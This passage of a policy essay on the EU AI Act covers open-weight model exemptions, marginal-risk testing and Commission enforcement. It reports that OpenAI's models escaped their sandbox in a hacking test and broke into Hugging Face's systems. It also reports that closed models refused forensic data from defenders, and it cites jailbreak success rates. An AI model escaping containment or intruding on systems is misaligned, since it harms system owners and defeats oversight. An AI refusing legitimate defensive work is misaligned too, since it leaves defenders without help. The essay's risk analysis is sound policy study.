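The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, tried to put a price on Article 28b. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), published in December, estimated that compliance would cost between 0.07% and 1.34% of the total investment in a model. The highest share was for a model trained with 10^24 FLOP:

| Item | Estimated cost |
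|---|---|
| Internal evaluations (five staff for three months) | €362,500 |
| External evaluation | €101,162 |
| Technical documentation and quality management | €360,000 |
| Total compliance cost | €823,662 |
| Investment in the model, excluding compliance | €60,683,754 |

The Future Society acknowledged that its estimate was rough, but several of its assumptions raise the estimated cost. It used San Francisco salaries, which it put at two to three times European ones, and assumed that companies would use evaluators in addition to their existing safety teams. Its conclusion that the cost was negligible is plausible for the companies it studied.

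The Future Society's analysis does not address unfunded volunteers. It looked only at private-sector models of 10^24 FLOP and above, and counted ten of them, made by six companies: Anthropic, Baidu, Google, Inflection, Microsoft and OpenAI. About two-thirds of the €60.7 million is a year's pay for developers, estimated from OpenAI's staff costs. Volunteer groups have no payroll, and they often train on donated computing time. Such a group might have spent almost no money on its model, so €823,662 would be a very large bill even if it were a small percentage of what a company would have invested.

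The percentage also rises quickly for smaller models. The Future Society assumed that hardware and energy costs scale with training compute, while the €360,000 for documentation and quality management stays fixed. Extending the same assumptions to the earlier example of a 7-billion-parameter model, at 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, gives:

0.084 × €19.3 million ≈ €1.6 million for hardware and energy

€360,000 ÷ €1.6 million ≈ 22%

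This takes the method outside the range The Future Society designed it for, and a small project might document its model far more cheaply. But Parliament's text had no lower limit on compute, so models of this size could have faced the full list. The Future Society assumed that the final law would use compute thresholds, and it recommended strict rules only for models of 10^24 FLOP or more. Its figures are therefore compatible with the coalition's request for tiers.

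### Competing proposals in the autumn

The Mozilla Foundation proposed a "third way" when the negotiations stalled in November. Binding duties would grow with a model's capability, but a small company or research non-profit that released an advanced open model could apply for waivers from some of them. This would have matched the relief to the developer's resources. It would also have required regulators to judge each application and volunteer groups to find time to apply.

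Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, wanted much broader relief. Its paper, *The AI Act should promote grassroots innovation in open models*, proposed applying Article 28b only to models deployed, or intended for deployment, in high-risk systems. Open models offered commercially for other purposes would be subject only to general principles, such as fairness and transparency, on a best-efforts basis, and models shared for research would carry no obligations.

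Stability AI's intention test resembles the disclaimer in the Council's Article 4c, because a developer could say that it never intended high-risk use. The company added two safeguards. Authorities could infer intention from the circumstances of the release, including the developer's contracts and financial interests, and high-risk systems could use only models that complied with Article 28b. The second safeguard would have protected people affected by hiring or credit decisions, but it would not have applied to someone who downloaded a model to write malware, because that person is not supplying a high-risk system.

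A larger dispute then overshadowed the one about open source. In November Germany, France and Italy opposed binding rules for all foundation models, open or closed, and favoured codes of conduct and model cards. Table.Media's *AI Act: MPs reject waiver on regulation of foundation models* (2023) reported on 21 November that their opposition would probably deny binding rules the necessary majority in the Council, and that Parliament had rejected the three governments' plan.

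The Future of Life Institute replied in *Protect the EU AI Act* that companies could ignore voluntary codes, and that model cards relied on developers' own assessments. It presumed that the governments wanted to protect two European developers, Mistral of France and Aleph Alpha of Germany. Coulter, Mukherjee and Foo (2023) reported for Reuters, in *EU's AI Act could exclude open-source models from regulation*, that both companies had criticised EU proposals to regulate the technology. That is evidence of Mistral's opposition, but it does not show that Mistral obtained the open-source exemption. The governments' plan would have spared closed models as much as open ones.

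### The December deal

The exemption for open models appears in a leaked negotiating text of 6 December 2023, *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023). By then the negotiators had replaced Article 28b with a two-tier scheme. Documentation and copyright duties would apply to all general-purpose models, and further duties would apply to those with systemic risk. The text excluded open models from the Act except for the requirements for a copyright policy and a training summary, and the systemic-risk duties. Negotiators were still discussing a bracketed exception for duties along the supply chain.

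The same document contains an older version of the exemption, marked for deletion, that would also have freed open models below the systemic-risk tier from the copyright policy and training summary requirements. So the negotiators narrowed the exemption in the last days of drafting. They also proposed a recital saying that systemic risk depends partly on how a developer releases a model and whether people can remove its safeguards, two factors especially relevant to open weights.

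Reuters reported the leak on 7 December, while talks continued. The negotiators reached a provisional agreement the following evening, after 38 hours of talks, according to Open Future's *A first look at the copyright relevant parts* (2023). Parliament gave its final approval on 13 March 2024.

### The five requests and the final Act

The coalition got only part of what it asked for. The EU created the AI Office, but the Act does not define "AI component", and uploading a model to a public repository can still place it on the market. The research exclusions still do not cover testing in real-world conditions, so a public demonstration of an unreleased model may bring its developer under the Act.

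On foundation models, lawmakers adopted tiers, as the coalition had wanted, but then relieved open models of duties that the coalition had been willing to accept:

| Duty in Parliament's Article 28b | Coalition's proposal | Final Act, open model without systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Identify and reduce foreseeable risks | Baseline | No |
| Data governance | Baseline | No |
| Test performance, safety and cybersecurity | Commercial or above a threshold | No |
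| Reduce and log energy use | Commercial or above a threshold | No |
| Technical documentation and instructions | Baseline | No, but must publish usage information to qualify |
| Quality management system | Commercial or above a threshold | No |
| Registration in an EU database | Commercial or above a threshold | No |
| Keep documentation for ten years | Commercial or above a threshold | No |
| Generative AI: disclosure, safeguards against illegal content, summary of copyrighted training data | Baseline | Training summary only; disclosure rules apply to systems |

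The final Act is stricter on copyright than Parliament's Article 28b. It adds a requirement for a copyright policy and extends the required summary from copyrighted works to all training content.

The campaign may have influenced the outcome, but the waiver of documentation duties is poor evidence of this, because the coalition had not asked for it in its paper. Paul Keller, who announced the paper for Open Future, seemed puzzled by the waiver, writing that the tiers were very similar to the coalition's proposal but that "for some reason" lawmakers had gone further.

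The coalition had argued for lighter rules on the grounds that developers lacked money and staff, but the Act's exemption depends on the terms of release. Meta can therefore claim it for Muse Glimmer if the model does not pose systemic risk. BLOOM, one of the coalition's main examples of what volunteers and academics could achieve, might not qualify because its licence bans some uses.

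## The dispute over releasing the most capable models

The Act's open-source exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk, but the Act does not ban publishing their weights. Some safety advocates think it should, while open-science groups and much of the technology industry think a ban would do more harm than good.

### The case against release

Once a company publishes a model's weights, it cannot change or switch off the copies on other people's computers, as it could if the model ran only on its own servers. CFG's *Beyond the binary*, a think-tank report that rejects a simple choice between open and closed, accepts that nobody can contain a model after its release and that others can retrain it to get around its safeguards. The developer also cannot monitor how people use downloaded copies, whereas a company that hosts a model can spot suspicious requests and close accounts.

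The case against releasing the most capable models also depends on the claim that they could substantially help someone planning a cyberattack or a biological attack. If they could, the safest course is to keep them on the developer's servers.

Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina in Frankfurt (Oder), made the strongest European version of this argument two days after negotiators agreed on the Act. In *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results*, Hacker (2023) proposed lowering the systemic-risk threshold from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP, which would have covered GPT-3.5, Claude and Bard. He also recommended banning the open release of "quite highly-performing" models, giving 10^23 FLOP as an example, and allowing access to them only through a host. He argued that users can easily remove a downloaded model's safety layers, so he regarded such models as dual-use goods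 whose free distribution risked helping people make malware or commit biological and chemical terrorism. To preserve outside scrutiny, he wanted vetted researchers to have a legal right of access.

The Commission later chose 10^23 floating-point operations of training compute as its marker for a general-purpose model, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025). Hacker's proposed ban starts at the same level, so it would now cover almost every open general-purpose model.

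It would also have covered BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters and took roughly 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP to train on about 366 billion tokens. The volunteers and academics who made the model would have had to pay for servers to host it or keep it to themselves. Compute at this level is too poor a guide to danger to justify that requirement, whatever one thinks about releasing models at the frontier.

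### How much danger a release adds

Defenders of open weights mostly accept that people can misuse them. They ask how much danger a release adds, which they call its marginal risk:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

The marginal risk test considers only the danger an open model adds, because people already have search engines, textbooks and other models. ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions* traces the test's influence to a December 2023 policy brief led by Rishi Bommasani of Stanford. Bommasani's group found limited evidence of added danger and advised against blanket restrictions. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration took a similar view in July 2024, recommending that the government monitor the evidence before restricting anything.

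The test is fair, but it misses cumulative effects. Each release raises the baseline for the next, so a series of releases can add a great deal even if each one adds little. The answer also changes as models improve, so a finding from 2023 cannot settle the question for 2026.

Closed models are less secure than the safety case against open release tends to assume. The second 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report*, an expert assessment chaired by Yoshua Bengio, cites tests in which sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. But a company that hosts a closed model can detect repeated attempts and block further ones. The 2026 edition, as summarised by the policy institute IISD, found that misuse is harder to prevent and trace with open-weight models.

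Some developers also release models whose safeguards are weak to begin with. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when evaluators used a common jailbreaking technique (a way of getting a model to ignore its safety training), compared with 8% for American reference models. The gap reflects DeepSeek's training choices more than its decision to publish weights, since the evaluators were not testing altered copies. But publishing the weights does make the weakness permanent in the copies people already have, because DeepSeek cannot patch them.

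OpenAI ran a more direct test of marginal risk in 2025, before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assumed that attackers would retrain the model, so they trained versions of it to be as capable as possible at biological threat tasks and hacking challenges. The retrained versions still performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss increased biological capability slightly at most. OpenAI had a commercial interest in this result, but the test's design is sound because few attackers could match the company's skill and computing power.

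A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model's weights. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters after filtering text relevant to biological threats out of the training data. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of such text, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example through a search tool. The method may also work poorly for hacking, because the knowledge an attacker needs overlaps heavily with ordinary programming. The models tested were also far smaller than those now in dispute.

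The 2025 experiments gave good grounds for releasing models like gpt-oss, but much weaker grounds for releasing the strongest models of 2026. The results were reassuring partly because open models trailed closed models that were not very dangerous themselves. The *International AI Safety Report* update put the lag at less than a year. ComplexDiscovery reported that by late July 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had scored Moonshot's Kimi K3 about three points behind the strongest closed model on its index. General benchmarks do not measure skill at hacking or biology, so the score does not prove that K3 is dangerous. Moonshot would have needed to run a test like OpenAI's to find out how much danger K3 added.

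### Defence, independence and the July letter

An incident that same month gave open-weight advocates their best example. During an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. According to ComplexDiscovery, Hugging Face used a Chinese open model to help contain the attack because leading American closed models could not distinguish defenders from attackers and refused to process the forensic data. The attacking models were also closed, so keeping their weights private had not prevented the harm.

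This is only one case, and closed developers could address the problem by giving verified defenders a less restricted model. Defenders with their own copy of an open model do not have to wait for that, but attackers can download the same model, and it is unclear which side gains more.

Open weights also reduce Europe's dependence on foreign companies. A European hospital or ministry can keep running a downloaded model if its developer raises prices or withdraws the service, and it can keep its data on site. *EU Agencies Test Chinese Open-Weight AI Models* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported in October that EU agencies were evaluating Chinese models on secure infrastructure. The agencies would have far less control over a model that ran only on servers in China, but they would still depend on a Chinese company for the next version. Hacker also worried about dependence, but wanted to reduce it by spending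 billions of euros of public money on European AI.

The argument about competition has come mostly from the United States, where K3 started a debate about banning Chinese open models (Feng, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*). On 24 July Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, published an industry letter titled "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". Its signatories urged Washington to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They argued that open weights strengthen competition, free customers from dependence on one supplier and give defenders the tools attackers already have. *China* (2026), a briefing by the consultancy AKE Group, also argues that restrictions would let Chinese laboratories that face no such limits dominate.

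Twenty-five organisations signed at first, including Microsoft, Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face. Four days later, ComplexDiscovery counted 77 signatories, among them OpenAI and Google, which keep their best models closed. Many signatories would profit from what they asked for. Nvidia sells the chips that people use to run downloaded models, and Meta and Mistral publish model weights.

Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban, and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He rejected the claim that openness reliably favours defenders, and asked for safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. This disagreement is much narrower than the one Hacker's proposal would have caused. It is about who tests a model before release and whether a bad result can block it, and the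 EU already has rules on both.

### What the Code of Practice requires before and after release

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out how signatories should manage systemic risk. The code treats open release as a factor that affects risk, not as something to forbid. Most of the work has to happen before the weights go out:

1. The developer adopts a framework for managing risk, and confirms it at least two weeks before placing the model on the market.
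2. It assesses four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. It must also look for others.
3. It decides whether the risks are acceptable, leaving a safety margin for safeguards that people might circumvent or deactivate.
4. It proceeds only if they are acceptable, and sends the AI Office a report justifying that decision, normally by the time the model reaches the market.

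The safeguards must suit the way the developer plans to distribute the model and must hold up against attacks, including retraining. This standard is hard to meet with open weights, because anyone who downloads a model can leave out the input and output filters that protect a hosted version. The code's other examples include filtering the training data and holding back the weights at first while observing how people use a hosted version. A developer that cannot make the risks acceptable with safeguards must not publish the weights, so for some models the code amounts to a ban on open release. However, the developer itself decides whether the risks are acceptable, using criteria it has written.

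Publication changes what the remaining duties can achieve:

| Duty | While the developer controls the weights | After it publishes them |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the weights from theft | Applies | Ends |
| Monitor the model | Can include the developer's own usage data | Continues, mainly through user feedback, public forums, known malware and outside research |
| Give outside evaluators access | Through an interface or on supplied hardware | Download can suffice, but a version with fewer safeguards may need separate access |
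| Report serious incidents | Within 2 to 15 days of learning of the model's involvement | Same deadlines, but the developer will learn of fewer incidents |
| Respond if risks become unacceptable | Change, restrict or switch off the model | Stop distributing it, without affecting existing copies |

The security duty ends once a model's weights are public, since nobody can steal what is free to download. The code also exempts any model that is less capable than at least one model with public weights, on the marginal-risk reasoning that stealing the weaker model gives a thief nothing new. One release can therefore lower the security requirements for other companies. Once Moonshot published K3, any signatory with a less capable model could claim the exemption, even if it never meant to release its own weights. The code does not explain how to compare two models when each is better at different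 things.

### Kimi K3 and Mistral Large 4

Moonshot unveiled K3 in mid-July 2026. Reuters' *China’s Moonshot unveils world’s largest open AI model* (2026) gave its size as 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot released the weights on 27 July, after less than two weeks of hosted use and six days before the Commission gained its enforcement powers.

Moonshot has not published K3's training compute. The formula from the guidelines gives the number of training tokens at which a model reaches the systemic-risk threshold:

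D = 10^25 ÷ (6 × P)

If K3 used all 2.8 trillion parameters for every token, it would reach the threshold after training on only 0.6 trillion tokens, far fewer than developers now use for a large model. But models of this size are usually sparse, and only the parameters they use for each token count towards P. If K3 used 50 billion per token, it would reach the threshold after 33 trillion tokens. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 had a trillion parameters but used only 32 billion per token, and training it on 15.5 trillion tokens took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, well under the threshold. K3 may exceed the threshold, but its size alone is not enough to establish that.

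The Commission can designate a model based on its capabilities, even without the compute figure. Pinsent Masons' *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review* reported that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier pointed this out in early 2025, after DeepSeek had shown that developers could reach the frontier with less compute. K3 is a strong candidate for designation. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the drafters of the code's safety chapter assumed that systemic-risk duties would apply to the roughly 5 to 15 providers whose models match the most advanced. AKE Group reported that independent evaluators ranked K3 third among all model families on several benchmarks.

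It is not publicly known whether Moonshot has notified the AI Office, and providers send notifications through a system that the European Commission describes as confidential. Moonshot was not among the signatories in September 2026, when the Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code. It can comply with the AI Act by other means, but must then show the AI Office how. In October it released an upgraded Kimi with a deliberately limited ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026). In an open-weight model, such a limit is effective only if it remains after others retrain the model.

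Mistral released the weights of Large 4, a model with a trillion parameters, in late October 2026, as The Next Web reported. As with K3, its training compute and any notification are not public. Unlike K3's developer, Mistral has signed the whole code, so if Large 4 poses systemic risk, Mistral has promised to complete the assessment before release and to give the AI Office its reasons for going ahead. The Commission also had its full powers by then, so Large 4 is a better test than K3 of whether the rules can influence an open release.

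### Information requests and recalls

The Commission's first formal step was to request information from AI companies. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, dates the first requests to 24 August 2026 and says that companies with systemic-risk models received extra questions. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, counted more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia.

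Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, described the questions in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. More than 30 companies had to explain how they complied with copyright rules. Some developers of the most advanced models also had to explain how they prevented theft of their models, what access they gave outside evaluators and how they monitored use after release. For a model like K3, the question about theft no longer matters, and the one about monitoring is hard to answer well. Virkkunen did not name the recipients, and Mistral did not immediately respond when Euractiv asked whether it was one. On 1 September, Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) quoted her as saying she was ready to take every step necessary to make companies meet their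 obligations.

The last step is a recall, which the European Commission's page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* lists among the measures available when dialogue with a provider is not enough. On 11 September, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, Regnier said publicly that "in extreme cases" the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

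A recall would work well against a hosted model, because the company can switch it off. If the Commission ordered a recall of K3, Moonshot could delete its official repository and close its own service to Europeans. It could not delete the copies that companies, researchers and other hosts already hold, and the order would not bind them, because it is addressed to the provider. Many ordinary users would move to another model if K3 disappeared from its official page, but a determined attacker would need only one surviving copy.

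The Commission would also find it easier to put pressure on Mistral than on Moonshot. Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission's powers cover any company offering a model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters. But Mistral has its offices, staff and many customers in Europe, while a Chinese company with little business there would lose less by ignoring a fine. For open weights, the threat of a fine or a recall mainly influences developers before release, when they can still decide to wait, and it is less likely to deter those with little to lose in Europe.
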